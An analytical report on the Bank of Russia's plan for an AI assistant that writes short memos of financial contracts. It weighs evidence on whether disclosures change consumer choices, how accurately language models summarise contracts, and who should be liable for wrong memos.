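Another objection follows from an appeal that the Moscow Society for Consumer Protection, a non-governmental group, sent to the Bank of Russia. Sostav.ru's *В России число нарушений прав клиентов крупнейшими банками выросло более чем вдвое* (2026) reported the appeal on 2 December. The society wants the regulator to make the largest banks submit their standard contracts for checking. It argues that unfair terms are in the banks' standard documents from the start, but at present are discovered mainly through customers' complaints.

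The society does not mention the assistant, but its argument raises an awkward question for the project: why explain an unfair clause to a million customers instead of having the bank delete it? A memo could even make such a clause seem more acceptable, since the customer would have been clearly warned before agreeing to it.

The society supports its appeal with a count of the official warnings that supervisory bodies gave the 15 largest banks. They gave more than twice as many in January–October 2026 as in the same months of 2024. Warnings about unlawful debits rose 4.8 times and those about imposed services 3.4 times. A warning means that an authority saw signs of a violation, not that it proved one, so headlines about violations doubling overstate the data. Claims against banks to the financial ombudsman, who settles disputes over money between customers and firms, also rose, by 39% in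 2025 and by 129% as of the third quarter of 2026, according to Вести.Ru's *СМИ: число нарушений прав клиентов российскими банками выросло в 2,4 раза* (2026). The Bank of Russia reported a rise of only 1.3% in complaints against banks, so the size of the increase depends heavily on who is counting and what they count.

The regulator can reply that it already does both. In 2025 its consumer protection service got banks to correct about 4,000 contracts in the customers' favour, up from 13 the year before (the 2025 report). Most terms that surprise people are also lawful. A deposit whose rate drops after three months is legitimate, so checking standard contracts would not remove it. Short of banning such products, the only remedy is to explain their terms. For unfair terms, the society's proposal looks clearly better than a memo.

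### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over whether a short memo leads people to better choices. Mamuta's case holds only if it does, while the society's appeal and the regulator's own record with bans suggest that changing what firms may sell could help people more.

The FinTech Association is satisfied that language models can write such memos reliably, but Matyushenkov fears that they will present misreadings with confidence. How reliable they are also affects who should bear the cost of a mistake.

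The last question is whether an assistant inside the seller's own app can be neutral, and whether firms should have to offer it. The banks and the Bank of Russia agree on flexibility for now, but Mamuta has not ruled out requiring firms to offer the assistant, and the banks have not publicly accepted such a requirement.

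## Whether a short memo leads people to better choices

Russian customers already receive several short summaries of what they are about to sign, and the assistant's memo would add another. The memo can improve a choice only if the customer reads it, understands something she would otherwise have missed, and acts on it. In research on short disclosures, the results differ quite a lot between these steps.

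### What customers already receive

Russia's law on consumer credit requires lenders to print the full cost of credit in a frame on the first page of the contract, as a yearly percentage and in rubles. This figure combines interest with the loan's other required payments, which makes it harder to hide part of the price in fees. The rule also covers mortgages. A table of individual terms follows the frame, in a layout the Bank of Russia set in a 2014 directive. According to the regulator's study of loan contracts, the table has 18 rows, including the amount, term, rate, payments and penalties for paying late.

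A deposit contract has its own table of terms and a minimum guaranteed rate. Insurers have a key information document, a short standardised summary of a product's features, risks, terms and price. In its non-binding recommendations on selling through remote channels, the Bank of Russia counts all of these among the main documents of a sale. It refers to the law on banks for the deposit rate, but gives only a definition for the key information document. That definition covers insurance in general and does not mention kasko.

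| Product | What the customer already receives | What a memo could add |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Table of terms, minimum guaranteed rate | The loss on early withdrawal, in rubles |
| Mortgage | Full cost of credit | The new payment if the borrower drops the insurance |
| Credit card | Full cost of credit, table of individual terms | Transactions outside the interest-free period |
| Kasko | Key information document, policy, insurer's rules | Unusual exclusions from the insurer's rules |

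For deposits, the memo may add less than it seems. If the bank in the invented example calculates the minimum guaranteed rate over the full term, the contract will already show the memo's most useful number, 11.5%. The customer would still have to work out that withdrawing her money after three months earns her 25 rubles.

The existing forms have a row for each condition the regulator anticipated. They present price clearly but cover terms peculiar to one contract poorly, especially terms that depend on two clauses in different places. A memo could help most with these terms, and kasko buyers seem likely to benefit most because their contracts have long lists of exclusions.

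### Whether people read it

Many borrowers never finish reading the existing loan documents. In the Bank of Russia's study, 59% of recent borrowers said they had received, read and understood the individual terms of their last loan. Only 39% said the same of the general terms, and 43% had not received them or could not remember receiving them.

The true figures are probably worse. The regulator collected its 1,761 questionnaires through its own Telegram channel in November 2024, and people who follow a central bank on Telegram are not typical borrowers. About 87% of them had a degree, a fifth had some legal knowledge or experience, and only about 4% were over 55. They also rated their own understanding and were not tested on it.

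About three in ten of those who had received the terms but not read them saw no point in reading because they could not change anything. A shorter text would not solve this problem, since customers still could not negotiate the terms. They could go to another bank, but only if they saw the memo in time. About a fifth thought the terms were the same everywhere. A memo limited to unusual terms could show them otherwise, if they opened it.

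People who had not read the general terms also rated ways of getting them to read them. Putting the general and individual terms in one document rated highest, and a link to the document rated lowest. So a bank that shows the memo on the application screen will probably get more readers than one that puts it behind a link.

British savers were no more attentive. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure*, Adams, Hunt and colleagues (2019) describe randomised trials they ran with the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on 124,000 savings account holders at five firms. Afterwards, a research company phoned 761 savers from two of the trials. About 40% did not remember the statement or letter they had been sent. Of those who did, 60% in one trial and 75% in the other had skimmed it or stopped after the first page. Only about one person in ten agreed to be interviewed, and those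 who did were probably more engaged than the rest.

In *Disclosure* (2019), two financial regulators, Australia's Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and the Netherlands' Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), describe disclosure as competing for the consumer's attention. The memo would compete with the full cost of credit, the table and the key information document. Adams and colleagues add that regulators tend to consider each new disclosure separately and overlook how it affects attention to the others. If the memo drew customers' attention away from the full cost of credit, that would be a loss, because the law defines that figure exactly, while a language model would write the memo.

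### Whether people understand it

People who read a well-designed summary can learn a lot from it. The clearest evidence is in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007) by Lacko and Pappalardo, two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, an agency that acts against deceptive selling. They recruited 819 recent mortgage customers in 12 places across the country. Half saw the forms then in use, and half saw a new three-page form with all the key costs on the first page. Both groups answered questions about two hypothetical loans.

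Customers with the new form got 80% of the answers right, compared with 61% for those with the old forms. The gain was larger for complicated loans (from 56% to 78%) than for simple ones (from 66% to 82%). The share who could find the total up-front charges rose by 66 percentage points, and the share who noticed that the loan included optional insurance rose by 43 points. Borrowers with weaker credit records gained about as much as the others. The larger gain for complicated loans is encouraging for the Bank of Russia, whose assistant will start with products that have many conditions.

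However, displaying a term prominently does not guarantee that people will grasp it. One of the loans had a balloon payment, a single large sum due at the end. The new form highlighted it, but 30% of customers still missed it, the same share as with the old forms.

The new form also replaced the old ones during the test, whereas the Russian memo will be added to the existing paperwork. A customer who has to read both may gain less than 19 points. Lacko and Pappalardo were also able to refine a single layout before testing it, while the assistant will write a new text for each product or contract.

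An explanation can itself be hard to understand. In the Bank of Russia's study, respondents found a row on variable rates the most confusing of the 18 in the Russian loan table. The row gives the extra amount a borrower will pay if the rate rises by one percentage point, which is the kind of consequence a memo is supposed to spell out. The regulator's wording runs to about forty words in Russian, so the problem may be the language more than the idea. A model told to write "if the rate rises by one point, you will pay 14,000 rubles more" (an invented sum) could plausibly do better.

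ASIC and AFM make a more basic objection, that simplifying the disclosure does not make the product simpler. They also note that some firms make products complex on purpose. Even with a perfect memo, a deposit still has two rates and a penalty for early withdrawal, and the customer still has to judge for herself whether she might need the money in month seven.

### Whether people choose differently

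A few printed lines can change what people do with money. The best evidence comes from a study of American payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, for a fee of about $15 per $100. For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) printed information on the envelopes in which 77 shops of one chain handed over the cash. One version compared the loan's annual rate with the rates on credit cards, car loans and mortgages. Another added up the fees, showing that borrowing $300 for three months costs $270 from a payday lender and $15 on a credit card. A third showed how long borrowers usually take to repay.

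The researchers varied the envelopes at random by shop and day. About a fifth of the borrowers approached, 1,441 people, gave the researchers access to their loan records. Borrowers who got the ordinary envelope took out a loan in 54% of the following pay periods. The version with the dollar totals lowered this by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%, over roughly four months. The amount borrowed per pay period fell by $55, from an average of $235. Some envelopes contained a planner for cutting small expenses, which had no effect.

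Borrowers could have worked out the totals from the price list on the wall. In a small phone survey, though, many of those who named an annual rate put it at about 15%, apparently taking the number from the $15 fee. The actual rate is usually over 400%. The message with the annual rates had a less consistent effect than the one with the totals, although the experiment was too small to prove that the totals worked better. This is a good argument for including a sum in rubles in the Russian memo, even where the contract already gives the percentage.

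The 11% effect may not hold elsewhere. The records came from a single chain, so they don't show whether any borrowers went to a competitor, although the effect was just as large in the few areas with little or no competition. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit blog Credit Slips, points out that the result also assumes lenders do not react. A lender facing a permanent rule could change its prices, sales pitch or product.

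The British savings trials are less encouraging, and they are a better test of whether people chose well. The right decision about a loan is hard to know, because borrowing less may leave someone unable to pay a bill. Adams and colleagues cite research in which prompting people to repay card debt led to more overdraft fees. In most of their own trials, savers could switch to an account at the same firm that differed only in its higher interest rate. Switching took about 15 minutes and the average gain was $190 in the first year, so almost everyone should have switched.

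| What the savers received | Change in the share who moved their money, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Better rates on the front page of the annual statement | +1.9 |
| Better rates on the back page of a letter about a rate cut | No measurable change |
| A pre-filled switching form, added to a letter with better rates | +9 |
| A reminder of a rate cut | +5.3 by email, +4.2 by text |
| A text message about a rate cut, at another firm | +1.6 |

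Across all the trials, the share of savers who moved their money rose from 8.7% to 9.5%. The largest effect came from a form that savers only had to sign and post. The comparison group in that trial received the same information without the form, so making the better choice easier did more than describing it. As announced, the memo will describe a contract but will not make it easier to get a better one.

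More information did not always help, either. In the annual statement trial, showing only the firm's own best rate raised switching by 2.9 points, but showing competitors' rates as well raised it by only 1.8 points. Adams and colleagues suggest that too many options put people off. Memos that listed every condition might do the same.

A Russian customer will see the memo while she is buying a product, so she will probably pay more attention than the British savers, who had not been thinking about their accounts when the letters arrived. But the British letters included a better product and how much the saver would gain, whereas she will have to find an alternative herself. The first difference suggests a larger effect in Russia and the second a smaller one, so applying either the 11% or the 0.7 points to Russian deposits would be a guess.

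Some scholars would expect a short memo to do almost nothing to improve people's choices. *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that compulsory disclosure fails because of the politics that produce it, the incentives of the firms that must carry it out and, above all, people's limited ability to use it. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *Defending Disclosure*, a review of the book in The Regulatory Review, replies that it overreaches and ignores many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

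The reply is right about "cannot be fixed", since the American mortgage form fixed a good part of the misunderstanding and the payday envelopes changed behaviour. But as a prediction of what most customers will do, the pessimistic view fits the British trials well. ASIC and AFM conclude, more moderately, that disclosure should not be the default way to protect consumers. According to ASIC, their evidence is a decade of case studies from Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and in some of them disclosure added to the harm. Both regulators have every reason to want disclosure to work, so they are fairly credible when they report that it often doesn't, although case studies cannot show how often.

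Small effects can still be worthwhile. Suppose that half of 1,000 customers read the memo, 60% of those readers learn something new, and a tenth of those who learn something choose differently as a result. Then 30 people change their choice (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1), or 3%. A comprehension test of the same memo would show 60%, far more than the share who change their choice. But across a million contracts, 3% is 30,000 changed choices, and a memo costs little to produce. Bertrand and Morse defend their envelopes in a similar way. They leave open whether better disclosure is enough, and weigh the 11% effect against the low cost of achieving it.

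### When the memo arrives

A customer has usually finished comparing products by the time she sees a contract. She has picked a bank, filled in an application and perhaps waited for approval, and if she is taking out a mortgage, a seller may be waiting. In the interviews Lacko and Pappalardo held before their test, many borrowers had loans that cost much more or were more restrictive than they believed. Many of them had found out only when they completed the loan or later, and some apparently during the interview.

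Timing also mattered in the British trials. Emails that arrived in the two weeks before a rate cut were about twice as effective as emails at other times, even though waiting a few weeks cost savers very little. Adams and colleagues think a natural deadline makes a message easier to act on. By that reasoning, a signature is a good deadline, as long as the customer still has an alternative.

The Bank of Russia already applies this principle to add-on services. It recommends that firms show an add-on's main facts on the screen where the customer accepts or refuses it, without extra clicks. The text should be at least as noticeable as the consent wording. The same standard would suit the memo, and it is stricter than Mamuta's phrase about a memo that comes "together with the product".

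Customers could see a memo on the standard terms next to the advertised rate, while they are still comparing offers, and later a second memo with their own figures. The second could also affect their choice, because Russian law gives them some time to decide or cancel. A borrower has five working days to accept the individual terms of a consumer loan, and the lender cannot change them during that time. A car owner can normally cancel a new kasko policy within 14 days.

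A late memo can still help. The payday borrowers got their envelopes after signing, so the message could not affect that loan, but it did affect later ones. The effect seemed to grow from the first pay period to the second, perhaps because people needed time to save. A customer who learns of the early withdrawal penalty after opening a deposit can still avoid it, and someone with a new credit card can stop using it for cash. Kasko usually comes up for renewal every year. For these three products, a memo at signing could improve how people use what they have bought and what they buy next time. A mortgage borrower, who may never take out another, gets much less from it.

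### What the pilot set out to test

According to ПРАЙМ, the aims Mamuta gave for the pilot include consumers' understanding but not their choices. People who agree to test a memo will at least look at it, so such a test cannot show how many customers would open one in a banking app.

CNews reported that the FinTech Association hopes the assistant will lead to better choices and less mis-selling after its launch. An early fall in mis-selling looks doubtful. In spring 2026, volunteers from the Association for the Development of Financial Literacy posed as customers at 18 Russian banks and recorded 52 suspected cases of mis-selling in 169 checks. All 52 concerned investments or the long-term savings programme, which are not among the first four products the assistant will cover, and most involved something the staff had said or left out.

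At best, the pilot could produce a result similar to the American mortgage result. Only a trial with customers who are actually opening deposits could show whether the memo changed which deposit they chose.

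## Whether language models can summarise contracts reliably, and who answers for mistakes

If customers rely on the memo, a mistake in it can cost them money. Without error figures from the pilot, the best evidence comes from tests on other documents, mostly in English and mostly with models from outside Russia.

### How a memo can fail

Suppose a kasko policy contains five terms that the owner should know. She pays the first 30,000 rubles of any damage. The insurer pays nothing if the driver was under 25, or if a thief used keys left in the car. She must report an accident within three days, and only the insurer's own garage may do the repairs.

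A memo on this policy could go wrong in four ways. The model could leave out the age limit. It could misstate a term, for example by giving the owner ten days to report an accident. It could add cover for a replacement car during repairs, because many other policies offer it. Or it could summarise last year's rules, with an age limit of 21, because nobody had replaced the file.

Two measures catch most of these errors. *Coverage* is the share of the contract's important terms that the memo includes. *Support* is the share of the memo's statements that the contract confirms.

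A memo can score perfectly on support and still mislead. For example, a memo might make four statements: the policy covers theft, it covers collisions, it lasts a year, and the owner pays the first 30,000 rubles. The contract supports all four, so support is 100%. But the memo includes only one of the five important terms, so coverage is 20%, and the owner may lend the car to her 22-year-old son without knowing that the insurance won't cover him. If a firm measured only support, it would get its best scores from memos that contain very little.

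Neither measure catches an outdated file if the person checking uses the same file. Incomplete files cause similar trouble. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) tested an AI tool that explains websites' privacy policies. The software had downloaded only parts of four policies, which led to 13 incomplete answers. The model gave vague answers rather than inventing the missing parts, and a user could easily take a vague answer to mean that the policy had no such terms.

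Coverage also depends on who decides what is important. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading models grade the importance of the same details in medical consultations. The models' agreement was barely above chance (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). With written grading rules, agreement between two models reached 0.66, although that comparison used different models and more details. The verified prompts could serve as such rules if they list the terms each memo must cover. Listing these terms should be fairly easy for deposits and harder for kasko, because exclusions differ so much between insurers.

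### One prompt, four models

The Bank of Russia plans to check the prompts, but a prompt only partly determines a model's answer. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models with identical instructions on 510 American commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause. For each type, a model had to extract the clause or answer that the contract had none. Running every contract three times produced about 250,000 answers.

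| Model | Existing clauses it missed | Absent clauses it reported | Found clauses with an error in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 56.5% |

Llama missed four times as many clauses as Gemini, but Gemini reported more than twice as many clauses that did not exist. A lawyer who had read only the prompt could not have predicted either result, and could not tell what changes when a developer updates the model.

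The last column overstates the problem, because any missing exception was marked as an error and a memo leaves out minor exceptions on purpose. The figures therefore do not mean that half of all memos would be bad. Another AI model did the marking, and nobody checked its verdicts against those of human experts. The differences between types of clause are more informative. By the same standard, the models made errors in 65–74% of the clauses they found on amounts and obligations, which are the main subject of a memo on a financial product, but in only 29–35% of those on dates and periods.

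GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 had almost the same overall error rate, but GPT-5.2 more often added conditions and Qwen3 more often dropped them. Yadav and Gurugubelli consider added conditions safer where a missed obligation is costly, because a reviewer can see and reject them. This is probably true for bank customers too, even without a reviewer. An invented exclusion might put a customer off a good policy or make her ask about it, but she would learn of a missing exclusion only after an accident.

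Other tests have produced lower error rates. *ContractEval* (2025) counted how often models wrongly answered that a commercial contract had no relevant clause. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 1.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.5% and GPT-4.1 in 7%, but one small version of Qwen3 did so in more than 30%. Another small model, Gemma 3 4B, never made this mistake, perhaps because it was thorough or perhaps because it hardly ever answered that a clause was missing. In the privacy policy test, 12 of 368 answers (about 3%) left out relevant information, and another 12 repeated the company's reassuring marketing language.

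Newer models have since replaced most of these and probably miss less. However, a bank might not use the strongest model available. In a consultation paper, *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), the Bank of Russia cites a forecast that by 2027 organisations will use small specialised models three times as often as large general ones. Small models are cheaper, and a bank can run them on its own computers, which makes it easier to keep customers' data confidential. A small model trained specially on financial contracts might do well, but the Qwen3 result is a reason to test it first.

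### Unusual terms

The memo is most useful for terms a customer would not expect, and models may handle these worst. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers hid a clause in each of 119 recent contracts and asked six models to pick the hidden clause from several options. The models were right 87% of the time on average, and 93.6% when the clause matched the usual default. When the researchers flipped the orientation of contracts in a related test, accuracy was only about 60%.

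The assistant will not have to guess, since the clause will be in the file. But Yadav and Gurugubelli found something similar in models that had the full text. The models still often got amounts wrong, even though the prompt specified what did not count as each type of clause. The researchers suggest that the models had learned typical values, such as a liability cap of $5 million or $10 million, and that these overrode the instructions. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the other study. If it is right, a model might give the deadline for reporting an accident as the usual ten days when the insurer allows three.

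In *Generative Gap Filling*, all six models failed on the same five contracts, and the 15 hardest contracts accounted for about three quarters of the errors. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. If one model fails on a contract, others are therefore likely to fail on it too, so the Bank of Russia could reuse a collection of difficult contracts for every model it tests. It would have to measure each model's error rate separately, because the rates differed by a factor of four in the experiment with identical prompts. Comparing two models' memos would also catch fewer mistakes than if their errors were unrelated.

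### Checking one model with another

People can't read a million memos, so a firm will be tempted to have a second model check them. Fox and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of medical notes, each pairing a clean note with a copy containing one fault. Across eight designs, the checkers gave the faulty copy the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the fault was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would do so in 50% of pairs.

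Rewording the checker's instructions did not make it usable. The checker did better when the model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the method that caught the most found only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the others.

Yadav and Gurugubelli got a similar result with contracts when they had several copies of a model debate each answer. The debate cut the number of invented clauses from 524 to 287, but errors in the content of real clauses fell only from 642 to 641.

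Automatic checks should therefore catch additions fairly well. This is useful because *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a study of book summaries, found that 95% of the unfaithful content came from outside the book and 5% distorted what was in it. Those figures exclude omissions, which made up 54–86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written medical notes that Fox and colleagues cite. The errors that remain after an automatic check will therefore probably be mostly omissions, which a customer cannot see either.

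Contracts are easier to check than medical conversations in one respect, because the regulator can decide in advance which terms to look for. Human checking seems necessary for the rest. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats false statements as unavoidable and describes using software to flag omissions and unsupported claims for a person to examine. This would be practical for memos on standard terms, but hardly for individual ones.

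The Bank of Russia may be a little too optimistic about retrieval, where a model looks up documents before it answers. In its consultation paper, the bank describes retrieval as solving the problems of outdated data and false statements. But in a study cited in the deposition paper, leading legal research tools produced false content more than 17% of the time despite using retrieval. Those tools had to search large collections of legal texts, which is harder than reading one contract, so the assistant should do better, but a model can still summarise a contract incorrectly when it has the right document.

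### Tests in Russian

There is very little public evidence on how well language models read Russian contracts. *TenetBench* (2026), a set of Russian tests on professional codes of ethics, describes two attempts to test legal reasoning. One has 846 tasks, none of which experts have reviewed yet. The other ranks models on 30 cases from Russian court practice, but its makers have not published the cases or the expected reasoning, so outsiders cannot check the results.

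*Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes POLLUX, a broad test of Russian-speaking models that includes contracts. Its official and business texts are 500 to 2,000 characters long, or about a page at most. A good result on one page is weak evidence that a model can summarise a forty-page mortgage contract in which one clause changes the meaning of another thirty pages earlier.

Some of the models in the pilot may have an advantage in Russian. Sber's developers built GigaChat specifically for the language, as they explain in *GigaChat Family* (2025). This could help with the long sentences of Russian legal prose, but it is not evidence that the model summarises exclusions or penalties accurately. British research does not establish such accuracy either. For *Money talks*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain financial terms in simpler language, but both models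 are now old, and defining a term is much easier than summarising a contract.

### From one term to a million memos

If a hypothetical 1% of memos were faulty, a million contracts would produce 10,000 faulty memos. Even 1% may be hard to achieve, because a memo contains many terms and a mistake in any of them makes it faulty. If a memo covers ten terms and the model has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, 9.6% of memos will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). The real share would be somewhat lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult contracts, and many of the errors would be harmless.

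If a bank shows the same memo to everyone who opens a certain deposit, a mistake in it reaches every customer, but a single complaint is enough for the bank to find and correct it for all of them. With a new memo for each contract, mistakes would be scattered, and most would probably go unnoticed.

The Bank of Russia could estimate the rate of serious errors at modest cost. If specialists checked 300 randomly chosen memos on one product and found no serious errors, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all memos on that product contained one.

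### When the memo and the contract differ

If the memo and the contract differ, the contract will usually prevail. Under Article 431 of Russia's Civil Code, courts interpret a contract by the literal meaning of its words, and a memo is not part of the contract unless the parties make it so. If the memo for the invented deposit left out the penalty for early withdrawal, a customer who took her money out after three months would still be entitled to only 25 rubles in interest. The memo might help her if the penalty clause was unclear, because a court can then consider the parties' dealings before they signed. The Supreme Court has also told judges to interpret unclear terms against the side that drafted them, normally the bank.

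Her better argument would be that the bank misinformed her. The consumer protection law requires sellers to give buyers accurate information that allows them to choose properly. A buyer who did not get it can withdraw from the contract within a reasonable time and claim a refund and other losses. The court must assume that she has no special knowledge. In 2012 the Supreme Court instructed courts to apply these information rules to financial services too. The bank would reply that the full contract it gave her was correct. It is uncertain which argument would win, because the rules are general and nobody wrote them with AI memos in mind.

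Winning might not help much either. A kasko policyholder who withdraws gets her premium back, but she needs the price of the stolen car. To recover that as a loss, she would have to show that with a correct memo she would have bought a policy that covered the theft, or would not have left the keys in the car. Most people would struggle to prove this.

A Canadian tribunal faced a similar conflict in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares, while another page of its website had the correct rule. The tribunal made the airline pay, and saw no reason why he should have known which part of the site to trust. The decision does not bind Russian courts, and a signed contract carries more weight than a web page. But a customer with a wrong memo in her banking app would be in much the same position as the passenger, especially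 if the memo had the central bank's name on it.

### What the Bank of Russia already asks of firms

The Bank of Russia has two sets of recommendations on AI that would apply to the assistant. The first is its July 2025 code of ethics, *Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке*. In it, the regulator advises firms to tell customers when they use AI, unless this is obvious, and to inform them fully about the risks. Firms should also label text that a large model has generated, unless customers face no risk of harm, an exception that would be hard to justify for a memo on a mortgage.

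Under the code, customers should also be able to deal with an employee instead of the AI, and to have an employee review a decision made with AI. A memo is not a decision in this sense, so the right to a review may not cover it. Staff should supervise any AI system that the firm has rated as high-risk. When setting the rating, a firm should consider how many customers the system serves and whether an outside company developed it. Both factors would point towards a higher rating for the assistant.

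Under the code, firms should also set quality targets for their AI, check regularly whether it meets them, keep a record of incidents and let customers complain. But each firm chooses its own targets, so one bank could tolerate one missing exclusion per hundred memos while another tolerated one per ten, and both would be following the code. The Bank of Russia will need a common target if the memos are to be equally good at every firm.

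The second document, from June 2026, concerns security. The Bank of Russia's English summary, *AI security in finance* (2026), gives an employee confirming a payment prepared by AI as its main example of human review. The full Russian text advises such review only for automatic operations in critical processes where the firm itself has judged the risk to be high. A memo would probably not be covered, even though a mistake about a mortgage could cost a customer more than a wrong payment.

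Other parts of the text are more relevant to the assistant. The Bank of Russia defines AI hallucinations as meaningless, incorrect or mistaken output that may look plausible, and lists them among the risks firms should consider. It recommends that firms log a model's inputs and outputs, monitor whether the model is working normally, and record its version each time they retrain it. With such records, a bank could find every customer who received a memo from a faulty version. The regulator also wants contracts with AI suppliers to make the supplier liable for security breaches. A bad summary is not normally a security breach, so a bank that wanted its supplier to share the cost of wrong memos would have to negotiate this separately.

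According to the consultation paper, the Bank of Russia will monitor whether firms follow the code and will work with them to collect examples of good practice. ПРАЙМ reports that in its latest Financial Stability Review, the regulator says it is a pressing question whether current regulation is sufficient and who is liable for what AI agents do. AI agents act for the user, for instance by making a payment. The planned assistant is a simpler case because it will only write a memo.

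### Who should answer for a wrong memo

Matyushenkov argues that firms must answer for the AI in their own services. In his view, someone who asks a general chatbot about a loan and follows its answer is mainly responsible for the result, but a firm that offers its customers personalised recommendations cannot shift responsibility onto the technology.

The argument seems to apply to the memo even though it will not be a recommendation. The firm wrote the contract and employs lawyers who understand it, so it can find an error far more easily than the customer, who would have to read the whole contract that the memo is supposed to save her from reading. The FinTech Association also encourages customers to rely on the memo by promising that they need not fear missing important conditions (CNews). That promise is worth very little if customers bear the losses from the memo's errors.

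The firms can reasonably reply that the Bank of Russia will approve the prompts, and may approve the model as well, so a bank could follow every instruction and still have to pay for a mistake it could not prevent. During the voluntary stage, such a bank could decline to offer the assistant. If it did offer it, its lawyers would want the memo to mention every term that might lead to a claim, which would make the memo nearly as long as the contract.

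This is a good argument for sharing the cost, but not for leaving it with the customer. The firm could compensate her first, then recover the money from the model's supplier if the supplier was at fault. If the approved prompt caused the omission, penalising a firm that had followed it would be unfair, and the Bank of Russia would need to correct the prompt for everyone. A firm that supplied an old file or ignored known errors would have no such excuse. The regulator could keep memos short by limiting liability to the terms on its list for each product.

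Mamuta has not said who will compensate customers, whether the memo will have any legal force, what error rate the Bank of Russia would accept, or whether an employee will check memos before customers see them. The letter of recommendation could settle some of these questions. It could also ask firms to give each customer a copy of the memo to keep, marked with the date and the model version. Otherwise, if a customer complains about a firm, the only record of what she read may be in that firm's log.

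## Whether the assistant can be neutral, and whether it should be compulsory

Neutrality could mean that the assistant treats every firm alike, describing the same clause in the same way whether Sber or a small regional bank wrote it. It could also mean that the seller has no influence over what the customer reads, or that the assistant explains a product without recommending it and leaves the decision to the customer. An assistant could be neutral in one of these senses but not in another.

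### What "equidistant" covers

Mamuta's word "equidistant" refers to equal treatment of firms. He came close to addressing independence when he said in ПРАЙМ that no firm would benefit from its own built-in system, but he was still talking about competition between firms. "Equidistant" doesn't cover recommendations, although his description of a tool that only summarises does.

The customer is not one of the participants he had in mind. If the verified prompts left out early withdrawal, every bank's memo would omit the penalty for it. The memos would be equidistant, because no bank would gain on another, but they would favour all the banks over their customers.

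A rule that applies equally to all firms can still favour some of them. If the prompts limited each memo to five points, the memo would list every unpleasant condition for a bank that had four, but leave out four for a bank that had nine. The limit would make memos easier to read, but it would help the firms with the worst contracts. Ending each memo with the number of further conditions the model found would reduce this advantage.

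### Explaining a product or choosing one

Some press reports, including Парламентская газета's, describe a tool for choosing products instead of one that explains a contract. The confusion is understandable, because the Bank of Russia is interested in both. ПРАЙМ's *ЦБ продолжит содействовать внедрению ИИ для повышения качества финуслуг* (2026) quotes the regulator's draft strategy for the financial market in 2027–2029, which mentions AI that selects products to suit a person's needs, personalised recommendations, and AI summaries of product terms. The pilot dealt with the summaries.

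Even a summary requires some judgement. "The rate falls to 10% after three months" and "you go on earning 10% after three months" describe the same clause, but only the first sounds like a warning. The order of the points also matters. Under the Bank of Russia's consultation paper of November 2025, AI would summarise a product's key features, rank them and explain their possible effect on the customer. A ranking by rubles gained or lost would be fairly easy to defend because anyone could recalculate it, but neutral wording is harder to define.

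Recommending a product would be harder still, because the assistant would need information about other firms' products, and the sources of that information may have their own interests. CNews' *Более 40% ответов нейросетей о банках ссылаются на финансовые маркетплейсы* (2026) reports that over 40% of AI answers about banks refer to financial marketplaces, websites that list many firms' products and usually earn money from those firms. The finding comes from an AI monitoring service and Sravni, a marketplace that benefits if banks believe chatbots rely on sites like its own. Commercial interests could influence a recommendation through these references, though a reference alone doesn't show that an answer favoured anyone. An assistant that reads only the contract avoids this problem because it doesn't use outside sources.

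At the Bank of Russia's Financial Congress on 2 July 2026, Mamuta noted that banks already use emotional appeals to keep customers longer. He thought that people might in future pay less attention to choosing a bank and trust their AI helpers more. According to ПРАЙМ, he promised that the central bank would watch for new technology being used to manipulate people's choices. He also said people must be sure that these helpers work in their interests.

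He did not say how the Bank of Russia would detect manipulation. But working in the customer's interests is a stricter standard than equidistance from the banks, and it would suit the memo too. Memos that omitted the same penalty at every bank would be equidistant but would not serve the customer.

### A memo inside the seller's app

The verified prompts determine what the model looks for in the contract, but the seller designs the screen around the memo. A bank could place the memo beside a countdown to the end of a special rate, or put its own chatbot underneath. A customer who has just read that her rate will fall to 10% might ask the chatbot whether she should worry. The bank writes the chatbot's instructions, so the answer could be true and still lead her to dismiss a reasonable doubt.

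Because the seller writes the contract, it could also influence the assistant's memo through the contract's wording. In the test on privacy policies, the AI tool sometimes repeated the company's reassuring marketing language. A bank with access to the assistant could try several drafts of a clause and keep the one that produced the mildest memo, without breaking any rule about prompts. Keeping the prompts secret would not prevent this, since the bank would only need to submit its drafts and read the results. The Bank of Russia might therefore do better to publish the prompts, so that consumer groups could run the same experiment.

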